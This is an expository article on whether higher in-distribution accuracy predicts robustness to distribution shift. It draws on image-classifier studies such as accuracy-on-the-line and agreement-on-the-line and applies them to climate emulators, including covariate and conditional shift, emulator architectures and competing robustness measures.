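# Does higher in-distribution accuracy predict robustness to distribution shift? Evidence from machine learning and climate emulation

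## Distribution shift and climate emulators

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the data it is later used on. Developers usually choose between models by their accuracy on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. Experiments are needed to determine whether this accuracy also predicts performance under distribution shift, and most so far have used image classifiers.

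A climate emulator is a fast statistical or machine-learning model that imitates all or part of an Earth system model (ESM), a physics-based simulation of the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice. Distribution shift is an acute problem for emulators because many learn from the past climate, but people mainly want to use them for a climate that has moved outside that range.

Suppose a flood-planning agency needs rainfall maps for 2080 and has two emulators that could produce them. Its analysts have tested both on past years, and one made smaller errors. Nobody can check either against 2080. Schmidt, Benson and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?* that the periods that matter in climate research extend far beyond what anyone can verify directly. The agency still has to pick one, and most of its evidence is how the two scored on past years.

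### Two ways for the data to differ

Write $X$ for an emulator's inputs and $Y$ for the climate variables it predicts. The training data come from a joint distribution, which splits into two factors:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)$$

$P(X)$ is the distribution of inputs, and $P(Y\mid X)$ is the distribution of outputs for a given input. In-distribution (ID) data come from the same joint distribution as the task's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different one. If an emulator trains on a random nine tenths of the months between 1850 and 2014, the remaining tenth is an ID test, and the months of 2080 are an OOD test.

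Whether the year 2080 is OOD depends on the training data. *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators* (Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) describes the design of ClimateBench, a popular benchmark for emulators. The training data include simulations of the whole century under low and high emissions, and the test covers 2080 to 2100 under a medium-emissions pathway. The test pathway is new to the emulator but lies between pathways it was trained on, so the test is much easier than predicting 2080 after training only on data up to 2014.

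Covariate shift changes $P(X)$ but not $P(Y\mid X)$. For example, an emulator might receive the temperature and humidity of a column of air and predict how much the clouds in it will warm the air over the next half hour. In a warmer world, hot and moist columns become more common, but the physics that links a given column to its heating stays the same. In *No Epoch Like the Present*, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) interpret the change of seasons as covariate shift. Mass, momentum and energy obey the same conservation laws in January and July, but the distribution of inputs changes. They also found a statistically significant and growing shift in the state of the atmosphere since 1979.

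The training data constrain an emulator's approximation to $P(Y\mid X)$ only where those data are plentiful. If 2080 brings atmospheric columns hotter than any in the record, the true relation is unchanged there, but the emulator's approximation is a guess. Agana Navarro, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts*, use the term "no-analog" for climate states that outside forcing has pushed beyond the range of the historical training data.

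Conditional shift changes $P(Y\mid X)$. For example, an emulator might predict rainfall in Southeast Asia from global mean temperature alone. Two future scenarios can reach the same global temperature, one with heavy aerosol pollution (fine airborne particles, some of which cool the planet) and one with little. Aerosols alter regional rainfall in ways that global temperature doesn't capture, so the same $X$ goes with a different $Y$ in each scenario. Lütjens and colleagues note that a fixed relation to global temperature holds fairly well across scenarios for local temperature, but less well for local rainfall.

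Whether a change in climate produces covariate shift or conditional shift depends partly on the emulator's inputs. Adding aerosol maps to the rainfall emulator's inputs turns some of the conditional shift into covariate shift. This probably explains an apparent disagreement in the literature. Agana Navarro and colleagues, whose emulators take emissions as input, hold that climate change alters both $P(X)$ and $P(Y\mid X)$, while Stanley-Clamp and colleagues, whose emulators take the state of the atmosphere, treat the mapping as fixed. Both can be right, because the more completely the inputs describe the system, the less the mapping depends on omitted variables. No emulator receives the complete state, though, so pure covariate shift is an idealisation.

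### Ranking, loss and adequacy

Suppose the agency could measure its two emulators' errors in 2080, using root mean square error (RMSE), the typical size of a prediction error with large errors weighted more. In this invented example, emulator A's RMSE rises from 0.50 °C on the past to 0.65 °C in 2080, and emulator B's rises from 0.60 °C to 0.69 °C. We can use these numbers to distinguish three questions that people often confuse.

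One is about ranking: does the better ID model remain better OOD? Here it does, since A has the smaller error both times. Another is about loss, or how much worse each model gets. A common measure is relative degradation,

$$\frac{\text{RMSE}_{\text{OOD}} - \text{RMSE}_{\text{ID}}}{\text{RMSE}_{\text{ID}}} \times 100$$

which comes to 30% for A and 15% for B. Someone who looks only at loss would call B the more robust model, and someone who looks only at ranking would buy A. Neither has made an arithmetical mistake. They want different things from the word "robust".

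The agency also needs to know whether either model is good enough to use. If it can tolerate an error of 0.8 °C, both are, and it might as well take the cheaper one. If it needs 0.4 °C, neither is, and it doesn't matter which is better. Schmidt and colleagues borrow the phrase "adequacy for purpose" from the philosophy of science for the view that a model has value only relative to a particular task, so its value can't be judged from an abstract accuracy score. In their example, an emulator with daily output may be useless to a wind power forecaster, however accurate its daily values are.

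### What an Earth system model costs

An ESM divides the atmosphere and ocean into grid cells and solves equations for motion, heat, moisture and much else, one short time step at a time, for a century or more. Modelling centres coordinate their runs through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). CMIP (2026) gives three reasons why ESMs need more and more computation: finer grids need more cells and shorter time steps; modellers keep adding components, such as vegetation, chemistry and ice sheets; and the research requires many runs of many models.

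Acosta, Palomas and colleagues (2024), in *The computational and energy cost of simulation and storage for climate science*, collected performance figures from the project's sixth round, CMIP6. They report that UKESM1-0-LL, a fairly coarse model, simulated 4.3 years a day at the UK Met Office on 2,880 processor cores, using 16,074 core-hours per simulated year. At that speed, one run from 2015 to 2100 takes twenty days and about 1.4 million core-hours, not counting time in the queue.

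One run of a climate model is rarely enough. Lütjens and colleagues estimate that a more typical job, five runs of a 250-year pathway on a German model with a 100-kilometre grid, takes about 7.6 million core-hours, or $325,000 of rented cloud computing. At the top end, CMIP estimates that a kilometre-scale model costs roughly €25,000 per simulated year. Centres therefore run a few representative pathways, and anyone who wants a different one needs a substitute for the full model.

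An emulator is a substitute for an Earth system model (ESM). Most emulators learn from pairs of ESM inputs and outputs, then produce outputs for new inputs with a tiny fraction of the computation. Others learn from reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model.

An emulator's accuracy is measured against its target, so an emulator of an ESM is accurate when it matches the ESM, biases included. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) uses this "perfect model" setting. The ESM can simulate future years such as 2080, which gives researchers something to compare the emulator with. Most OOD tests of emulators rely on this setting. They measure whether the emulator still matches the ESM in new conditions, not whether the ESM is right about the real 2080.

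### Three kinds of emulator

Some emulators predict maps of the climate directly from emissions, without simulating the weather. *ClimateSet* (Kaltenborn, Lange and colleagues, 2023) presents a typical dataset, built from the output of 36 climate models. The inputs are emissions of carbon dioxide, methane, sulphur dioxide and black carbon (soot), and the outputs are monthly maps of temperature and precipitation. For these emulators, distribution shift means emissions unlike those in the training data.

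Other emulators replace only the small-scale physics inside a climate model. Clouds and turbulence are far smaller than a grid cell 100 kilometres wide, so a conventional model represents them with approximate formulas, known as parametrisations. A neural network can replace these formulas. It takes the state of the column of air above one grid cell and returns the heating and moistening due to the unresolved processes, and the host model computes everything else. For these emulators, distribution shift means columns of air in states that were rare or absent in training.

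A global atmosphere emulator replaces the whole atmospheric model. It takes the present state of the atmosphere, predicts the state a few hours later, and then uses that prediction as its next input. Its climate is the statistics of a very long run. The Ai2 Climate Emulator (ACE), from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, uses six-hour steps and a one-degree grid. Clark and colleagues report that their version simulates about 775 years a day on a single graphics processor. This speed isn't directly comparable with that of UKESM1-0-LL, because ACE has a simplified or prescribed ocean.

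ACE takes sea surface temperature and carbon dioxide as inputs, and in the training data of earlier versions the two rose together. An experiment that warms the ocean but holds carbon dioxide fixed breaks this correlation. This is covariate shift, which can occur even when each input lies within its training range.

When an emulator runs step by step, either alone or inside a host model, small errors feed into the next input and can compound, as Stanley-Clamp and colleagues point out. The emulator can therefore drift out of its training distribution even if emissions don't change.

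### Emission scenarios and internal variability

Future emissions are unknown, so climate scientists use a standard set of emission scenarios, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs). The first digit in a scenario's name identifies a storyline about how society develops, such as the "green road" of SSP1 or the "rocky road" of SSP3. The number after the hyphen, as Kaltenborn and colleagues explain, is the radiative forcing expected in 2100, which is the change in the planet's energy balance in watts per square metre. SSP1-2.6 is a low-emission scenario and SSP5-8.5 a very high one, with SSP2-4.5 and SSP3-7.0 in between. In CMIP6, the historical simulations end in 2014 and the scenario simulations begin in 2015.

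Emulator studies rely heavily on SSP5-8.5, a future that climate scientists no longer consider likely. Cockerill (2026) reported in *Scientists Rule Out a Worst-Case Climate Scenario* that scientists had dropped their worst case as "implausible". The Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium's explainer, *Scenarios for CMIP7*, states that the highest pathway in the new set has lower emissions than its predecessors, although warming under it could still exceed 4 °C by 2100. A test on SSP5-8.5 is therefore best read as a stress test, and an emulator that fails it may still perform well on the climate that actually occurs in 2080.

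Even with the scenario fixed, the future is not a single map. Start one ESM twice with a minute difference in the initial weather, and the two runs will have different warm years and wet decades. Internal variability is the name for fluctuations of this kind, which arise without any change in emissions or other outside forcing. At a given place, run number $m$ produces

$$y_m(t) = f(t) + \varepsilon_m(t)$$

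where $f$ is the response to the forcing, common to all runs, and $\varepsilon_m$ is the run's own fluctuation. Averaging $n$ independent runs keeps $f$ and shrinks the typical fluctuation by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. An average of three runs retains 58% of it, and an average of fifty retains 14%.

Lütjens and colleagues note that these fluctuations can equal or exceed the signal from emissions. Yearly swings of up to 1.5 °C remain around Greenland and Iceland even in an average of three runs of NorESM2-LM, a Norwegian model, and regional rainfall is noisier still. Emissions carry no information about $\varepsilon_m$, so even an emulator that reproduced $f$ perfectly would show an error against any single run. No emissions-to-climate emulator can remove this part of the error. Global atmosphere emulators, by contrast, generate their own fluctuations, which need the right size and pattern but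 needn't occur in the right years.

### Four architectures

The simplest emulator in common use is linear pattern scaling. In the version that Lütjens and colleagues built, one regression predicts global mean temperature $\hat T$ from cumulative carbon dioxide emissions $x$, and a separate regression for each grid cell $(i,j)$ predicts the local variable from $\hat T$:

$$\hat T = w x + b, \qquad \hat y_{ij} = w_{ij}\hat T + b_{ij}$$

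On a grid of 96 by 144 cells, the local step has 27,648 fitted parameters, which is very few by the standards of deep learning. The emulator extrapolates linearly beyond the range of its training data.

A convolutional network passes small filters, often three cells by three, across a map and applies the same weights at every position. This gives it a local spatial prior, a built-in assumption that nearby points matter most and that the same pattern can occur anywhere. The U-Net is a convolutional network that shrinks the map in stages, so that a small filter covers more of the globe, and then enlarges it back to full size. Direct links between matching stages preserve fine detail that the shrinking would otherwise lose.

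A ConvLSTM, or recurrent convolutional network, processes a sequence of maps and keeps a memory that is also a set of maps. At each step, learned gates set how much of the old memory to keep, how much of the new input to add and how much to output. Convolutions compute these gates, so the ConvLSTM keeps the local prior. The related CNN-LSTM first condenses each map with a convolutional network, then passes the results to a recurrent network. The CNN-LSTM that Lütjens and colleagues tested has a ten-year memory. Memory is useful because the climate responds to past emissions as well as present ones.

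Transformers, such as the large pre-trained climate model ClimaX, cut the map into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers. An attention layer computes a weight for every pair of patches from their contents, then updates each patch to a weighted average of itself and the others. When attention is global, this average covers the whole map, so conditions off Peru can affect the prediction for Indonesia within a single layer. A convolutional network would need many layers to do this, or would have to shrink the map a lot. Attention has no built-in preference for near patches over distant ones, so the model has to learn from data whether nearness matters.

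## The linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy

Researchers have studied the question of ranking more than the agency's other questions, though with photographs rather than climate maps. An image classifier labels photographs, and its accuracy is the share of labels it gets right. Anyone with enough time can collect new photographs, label them, and check whether the best model on the old test is still the best on the new one.

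### Rebuilding two test sets

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two of the most widely used benchmarks. CIFAR-10 consists of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, and ImageNet of over a million larger photographs in a thousand classes. Researchers had tuned models against the same test images for almost a decade, so the reported progress might have come from adapting to those particular images. Recht and colleagues went back to the original image sources and followed the original labelling instructions to collect 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

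Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Sampling error can't explain this, since with 10,000 images it amounts to about one point either way. But the ranking hardly changed. AlexNet, an early deep network, came 64th on the old ImageNet test and 64th on the new one. The new accuracies were close to a linear function of the old ones (in percentage points):

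$$\text{CIFAR-10:}\quad \text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.69\,\text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 72.7 \qquad\qquad \text{ImageNet:}\quad \text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,\text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2$$

Both slopes exceed 1, so each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of more than a point on the new one. If years of tuning had mainly fitted models to the old test images, later models should have gained less on the new images.

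Recht and colleagues suspect that the drop came from small differences in how people selected the images. They had shown online workers a grid of candidate photographs for each class and recorded what fraction of workers picked each photograph. From the same pool they built three ImageNet test sets, all correctly labelled. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the set that best matched the original selection rates and rose by 2.1 points on the set of photographs that almost every worker picked. A difference in selection that few people would think worth reporting therefore changed average accuracy by about 14 points, but a line still fitted the results well on all three sets, and the ranking of the models stayed largely the same.

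### Three thousand models

Rebuilding a test set is a mild sort of shift. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, investigated how far the pattern extends, using more than 3,000 trained models and 100,000 evaluations. For each pair of distributions they followed three steps:

1. Train many models on samples from the first distribution, varying the architecture, the amount of training data, the random seed and the optimisation method.
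2. Measure each model's accuracy on a test set from each distribution.
3. Plot each model as a point, with ID accuracy on one axis and OOD accuracy on the other, and look at the correlation.

Before fitting a line, they rescaled both axes with the probit transform. The probit, $\Phi^{-1}$, is the inverse of $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. It turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into about 1, and 97.7% into about 2. This stretches the ends of the scale, so the distance from 90% to 95% is greater than the distance from 50% to 55%.

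The reason for rescaling is that accuracy can't leave the range from 0 to 100%, while a straight line eventually does. The CIFAR-10 formula above gives zero for a model that scores 43% on the old test, and a negative accuracy for anything weaker. On the probit scale, a line can run on for ever and still correspond to possible accuracies:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + b$$

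Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, fitted $a = 0.842$ and $b = -0.216$ to neural networks on the new CIFAR-10 test. For a model with 95% ID accuracy, $\Phi^{-1}(0.95)$ is 1.645, the line gives 1.169, and converting back gives 88%, the same as the unscaled formula. For a model with 43% ID accuracy, the probit line gives a believable 36%, while the unscaled formula gives zero.

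Miller and colleagues obtained very tight fits. In this selection, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in rescaled OOD accuracy that the line accounts for. Recht and colleagues built the CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2 test sets.

| Training data | OOD test | What changed | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | New images, same source | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | Different image source | 949 | 0.991 |
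| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C Fog | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | New images, same source | 219 | 0.996 |
| YCB-Objects | YCB-Objects OOD | Lighting and texture of rendered objects | 39 | 0.975 |
| FMoW-WILDS | FMoW-WILDS OOD | Later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |

FMoW-WILDS is the closest of these to the agency's problem. Models learn to classify satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and are then tested on images from 2016 to 2018. This is a real shift from past to future, but the gap is a few years rather than most of a century.

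Miller and colleagues also tried to move models off the line by changing model size, regularisation and optimisation settings. They tested networks after every pass through the training data and trained on random subsets containing 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10. All of these variations moved models along the line, often a long way, but did not change the line ($R^2$ of 0.99 each time). Nearest neighbours, random forests and other methods that predate deep learning fell on the same line as the deep networks. Pre-training on other data, however, sometimes produced a separate trend.

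These results cover the models and training methods of 2021, and even then there were exceptions. Miller and colleagues found no precise linear trend for tumour detection in tissue images from a new hospital (the Camelyon17 dataset), and only a weak trend for images with added Gaussian noise. For wildlife photographs from new camera locations, $R^2$ was just 0.54 among models trained from scratch.

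It is also easy to build a model that breaks the trend. If a model on the line is changed to answer at random some fixed fraction of the time, both accuracies fall towards chance as that fraction grows. They follow a straight path on the ordinary scale, which is a curve on the probit scale, so the resulting models end up above the trend. These models are worse on both tests, but they show that the trend is an empirical regularity among models that people have trained to do well, not a mathematical necessity.

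### What the older bounds leave open

Learning theory already had results on distribution shift, typically of the form

$$|\text{acc}_{D}(f) - \text{acc}_{D'}(f)| \le d(D, D')$$

where $f$ is a model, $D$ and $D'$ are the two distributions, and $d$ is a distance between them. One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that $D$ and $D'$ give to any event.

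If the distance is 0.15, a model with 90% ID accuracy may have anywhere from 75% to 100% OOD accuracy, and a model with 85% ID accuracy may have anywhere from 70% to 100%, so either could be more accurate OOD. Such a bound narrowly constrains OOD accuracy only if the distance is close to zero, in which case the two accuracies are nearly equal. Miller and colleagues observed OOD accuracies that were well below the ID accuracies but still almost fully determined by them, which the bounds allow but don't predict. A tighter result requires assumptions about the shift or the models.

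### Skill, difficulty and a Gaussian model

The first such assumptions were deliberately simple. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), by the same team as the ImageNet study, treated a test set as a mixture of easy and hard images and the shift as a change in their proportions, which gives a straight line when the accuracies are plotted on the ordinary scale. In 2019 Recht and colleagues replaced the two kinds of image with a continuous difficulty $\tau$, normally distributed with mean $m$ and variance $v^2$, and gave each model a skill $s$. A model with skill $s$ classifies an image of difficulty $\tau$ correctly with probability $\Phi(s - \tau)$.

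That is the probability that a standard normal variable $Z$ satisfies $Z + \tau \le s$. Since $Z + \tau$ is normal with mean $m$ and variance $v^2 + 1$, the model's accuracy over the whole test set is

$$\text{acc} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s - m}{\sqrt{v^2 + 1}}\right)$$

The probit of accuracy is thus linear in skill on every test set, so the probit accuracies on any two test sets are linearly related. The weak point, as Miller and colleagues note, is that nobody knows what "difficulty" corresponds to in a real image.

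Their own model starts from the data instead. There are two equally common classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, centred on $\mu$ for one class and on $-\mu$ for the other, with the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction:

$$x \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu,\ \sigma^2 I_d)$$

The shift rescales the mean, pushes it in a random direction, and changes the spread:

$$\mu' = \alpha\mu + \beta\Delta, \qquad \sigma' = \gamma\sigma$$

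Here $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants, and $\Delta$ is a vector of length 1 that is equally likely to point in any direction.

A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$, so it is right when $y\,\theta^\top x$ is positive. That quantity is normal with mean $\theta^\top\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert$, which gives

$$\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(\theta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}\right)$$

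The probit transform strips off $\Phi$ and leaves the ratio inside, a measure of how well the classifier separates the classes relative to the noise. For the shifted data, put $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$ into the same ratio:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\theta^\top(\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta)}{\gamma\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert} = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

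The first term is a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, the same for every classifier. A weaker signal ($\alpha < 1$) or more noise ($\gamma > 1$) makes it flatter. The second term is the classifier's own departure from the line. Its last factor is the cosine of the angle between $\theta$ and $\Delta$, and in a space with many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the departure is no larger than

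$$\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

Miller and colleagues ran a simulation with $d = 100{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.7$, $\beta = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\sigma \approx 0.032$. With these values, a classifier with 84% ID accuracy should have about 76% OOD accuracy, and the bound puts the OOD accuracy between 71% and 80% with 95% probability. With 1,000 dimensions, the allowance would be ten times as large, which would make the bound practically useless. In the simulation, nearest neighbours and random forests followed the same line as the linear classifiers, although the theorem doesn't cover them.

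I would put most of the weight on one assumption, that $\Delta$ is independent of $\theta$.

Within the model, independence holds automatically for any classifier trained only on the original distribution, because the shift direction is random. Miller and colleagues also simulated a shift that violates it, with a $\Delta$ of length 0.03 pointing directly against one trained classifier. With the values above, that small shift lowers the OOD accuracy of a classifier with 84% ID accuracy from 76% to 59%. Real shifts aren't random draws, and they can violate independence without an adversary. If the training data contain a regularity that later disappears, every model that relied on it errs in the same direction. Pre-training on data that resemble the new distribution can also break independence, but in a way that raises OOD accuracy. The linear trend also fails if the shift changes the shape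 of the noise (its covariance) and not only its size.

### Models that fail on the same images

In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) started from the observation that image classifiers tend to get the same images right. They made no assumption about the shape of the data.

Suppose three models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each gets right every image that a weaker model does. Then all three models get 60% of the images right, only the better two get another 10% right, only the best gets a further 10% right, and all three get the remaining 20% wrong. A new test set changes the sizes of these groups. If both 10% groups grow or shrink by the same factor, the three models stay on a line. If one grows to 40% and the other vanishes, the accuracies could become 50%, 90% and 90%, and the models would no longer be on a line.

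So a linear trend requires similar models and a shift that doesn't change the bands too unevenly. Mania and Sra checked both requirements on 66 ImageNet models. For each pair, they measured how often the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong. This happened on fewer than 9% of images for every pair, and on fewer than 5% for about three quarters of pairs. If two models with accuracies of 60% and 70% erred independently, it would happen on 18% of images. They then measured how often each pattern of success and failure occurred among three models, excluding images that all three got right or all three got wrong. From ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, the frequency of a pattern fell by at most 31% or rose by at most 38%, give or take less than a percentage point.

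Within those limits, if three perfectly ordered models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, the middle one can be at most 5.5 points from the line through the other two. Mania and Sra constructed an example with independent errors, under a shift of the same size, in which the middle model is 16 points from the line.

Their analysis also gives some reason to doubt that the probit scale is special. For the 66 models, two straight segments on the ordinary scale fitted about as well as one line on the probit scale ($R^2$ of 0.997 against 0.998), so the good probit fit may be partly a coincidence. The analysis also doesn't explain why the models are so similar. A new model that is correct on different images from its predecessors need not lie on their line, which matters when comparing models as different as linear pattern scaling and a transformer.

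### Estimating OOD accuracy without labels

Estimating the slope and intercept of a line normally requires labelled OOD data, which the agency lacks. Baek, Jiang and colleagues found a way to estimate them for neural networks without such data. Their method uses agreement, the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, which can be computed without labels.

Whenever the networks' accuracies lay close to a line, the agreements between pairs of networks did too, and the two lines nearly coincided. On FMoW-WILDS, the slopes were 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement. The match was poorest on CIFAR-10.2, a second rebuilt test set, where the slopes were 0.768 and 0.839. When the accuracies didn't follow a line, the agreements didn't either, so a scattered agreement plot is a sign that ID accuracy may not reliably predict OOD accuracy.

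The simpler of their two estimators fits a line to the probit-scaled agreements and applies it to a model's ID accuracy. On CIFAR-10.1, the agreement line has slope 0.857 and intercept −0.205. For a model with 95% ID accuracy, the estimated OOD accuracy is 88.6%, compared with 87.9% from the accuracy line that the method is meant to recover.

The other estimator also uses each model's own OOD agreements. Write $A_i$ for the probit of model $i$'s accuracy and $G_{ij}$ for the probit of its agreement with model $j$, with a prime for the OOD versions. If both sets of points lie on the same line with slope $a$, then subtracting one equation from the other gives

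$$\frac{A'_i + A'_j}{2} = G'_{ij} + a\left(\frac{A_i + A_j}{2} - G_{ij}\right)$$

Every term on the right-hand side of the equation can be measured without OOD labels. Each pair of models gives one such equation, and with at least three models, least squares can solve for the unknown OOD accuracies. Baek and colleagues report average errors of 1.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1, 1.3 on FMoW-WILDS, 3.9 on CIFAR-10.2, and about 5 on the two datasets without a clear linear trend. Saved copies of a single network from different stages of training can be used instead of a collection of models, but the estimates are less precise.

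Climate emulators output numbers rather than labels, so the most relevant theory is probably in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023), which studies regression with a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed. It measures disagreement as the mean squared difference between two models' predictions. Whether out-of-distribution disagreement is a linear function of in-distribution disagreement depends on the size of the network and on what the two models share (training data or random weights). When it is linear, the line has the same slope as the line for error, but the intercept can differ. Ridge regularisation, a penalty on large weights, makes the relation only approximate.

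The agency could run several emulators on the emissions of a 2080 scenario and measure how much they disagree. But because the intercept is unknown, it couldn't infer from that disagreement how large their errors are.

For classification, *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* (Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter, 2025) obtains matching slopes and intercepts for the accuracy and agreement lines. The 2022 experiments had suggested that only neural networks behave this way, but the paper shows that linear classifiers can too. If a shift only rescales the class means or the noise, the random push $\beta\Delta$ disappears and every linear classifier lies exactly on the accuracy line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. Agreement also depends on how similar the two classifiers are, and the range of similarities that keeps it on its line narrows as the shift grows. When a few directions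 contain most of the variance in the data, similarities vary widely and the agreements can scatter even though the accuracies are perfectly aligned. It would be worse if agreements were aligned while accuracies scattered, since that would give false reassurance. The paper proves a lower bound that rules this out in its setting, because agreements must depart from their line as accuracies depart further from theirs.

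### How the estimates do on a wider range of shifts

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods for predicting OOD performance without labels, on 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. Besides agreement, the methods use signals such as a model's confidence or the stability of its answers under slight changes to the image. The benchmark scores each method by the rank correlation between its predictions and the models' true accuracies, where 1 is a perfect ordering and −1 is a perfectly reversed one. A method counts as effective on a dataset if it scores above 0.7.

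Nine of the ten methods were effective on CIFAR-10 images with artificial corruptions, the kind of test that earlier papers had mostly used, but none were effective on wildlife photographs from new camera locations. Agreement cleared the threshold on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than any other method, and scored 0.996 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.859 on satellite images. But it scored −0.64 on Camelyon17 and −0.53 on CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset, so anyone who used it to choose a model for either dataset would have tended to pick a bad one.

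CheXpert belongs to a group of three datasets on which almost everything failed. In each, the training data contain a misleading association and the test consists of cases that go against it. In the CelebA dataset of faces, for instance, the task is to recognise blond hair. Most blond people in the training data are women, and the test set is blond men. Models tend to label these men as not blond, with high confidence. Agreement scored only 0.16, plausibly because models that have picked up the same association agree on the same wrong answers.

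Yu and colleagues tested whether the collapse came from the narrow test groups rather than the misleading association. They used a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches and predicted performance separately for each of its seven categories, which are also narrow groups but have no strong misleading association. Five of the methods averaged between 0.64 and 0.79 per category, with no sign of the collapse.

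## Measures of robustness and why they rank models differently

As with emulators A and B, people who have measured OOD performance can still disagree about which model is more robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give an example of two classifiers whose accuracy falls under distribution shift, one from 80% to 75% and the other from 90% to 76%. They would call the first more robust because it loses 5 points rather than 14, although the second is still more accurate on the shifted data.

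### Error, drop and relative degradation

A model's error, $L$, is the share of wrong answers for a classifier and the RMSE for an emulator. Three common measures of robustness use only the model's own results: the OOD error, $L_{\text{OOD}}$; its difference from the ID error, $L_{\text{OOD}} - L_{\text{ID}}$; and relative degradation, which is that difference as a percentage of $L_{\text{ID}}$.

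Absolute OOD error shows which model makes smaller mistakes after the shift. It is also the only one of the three measures that the flood-planning agency can compare with a tolerance such as 0.4 °C. The difference between OOD and ID error, which for a classifier equals the drop in accuracy, is the amount by which the ID test understated the model's error after the shift. Relative degradation has no units, so it is convenient for comparing results for temperature and rainfall.

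These measures can conflict even when every model responds to the shift in the same way. Take a two-class problem in which accuracies follow a probit line, as in the trends that Miller and colleagues found, with slope 0.7 and passing through the origin. For a model with 90% ID accuracy, $\Phi^{-1}(0.90)$ is 1.282. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.897, which converts back to 81.5%. The same steps for other models give:

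| ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Drop (points) | Rise in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 80% | 72.2% | 7.8 | 39% |
| 90% | 81.5% | 8.5 | 85% |
| 95% | 87.5% | 7.5 | 150% |
| 99% | 94.8% | 4.2 | 417% |

The 95% model is more accurate than the 90% model on both tests and loses fewer points. But its error rises by 150%, from 5% to 12.5%, while the other model's error rises by 85%, from 10% to 18.5%. Judged by relative degradation, the more accurate model is therefore much less stable, and guessing by coin toss is perfectly stable because its expected error is the same on both tests.

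The trade-off between accuracy and relative stability in this example comes from arithmetic, because the slope is below 1 and accurate models have a small ID error to divide by. The example assumes nothing about architecture or training. So a finding that the most accurate models degrade most in percentage terms doesn't, on its own, show that they learned anything more fragile.

The drop in accuracy has a different problem: its ranking of models can change with the strength of the shift. With a slope of 0.3 instead of 0.7, the 90% model loses 25.0 points and the 95% model loses 26.1, so the better model now has the larger drop, although it is still more accurate OOD. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests models on image changes such as a cartoon style at several strengths, reports that rankings by accuracy drop do change with the strength and type of shift.

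Relative degradation in RMSE can also make the more accurate model look less robust. Suppose a shift adds 0.05 to the errors of two emulators, one with an ID error of 0.80 and the other with 1.00. The first degrades by 6.25% and the second by 5%, but the first emulator's error is still lower by 0.20. Agana Navarro and colleagues report errors in this range for their emulators, and the most accurate of them, ClimaX, also had the largest percentage increases in error.

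Equal additions may even understate the effect. If the shift introduces a new error unrelated to the old one, the squares add:

$$\text{RMSE}_{\text{OOD}} = \sqrt{\text{RMSE}_{\text{ID}}^2 + c^2}$$

With $c = 0.3$, the first emulator's value rises by 6.8%, from 0.80 to 0.854, and the second's by 4.4%, from 1.00 to 1.044.

### Models with little to lose

Consider an emulator that ignores its inputs and always predicts $\mu$, the average of its training data. On data with mean $\mu'$ and standard deviation $\sigma'$, its error is

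$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\sigma'^2 + (\mu' - \mu)^2}$$

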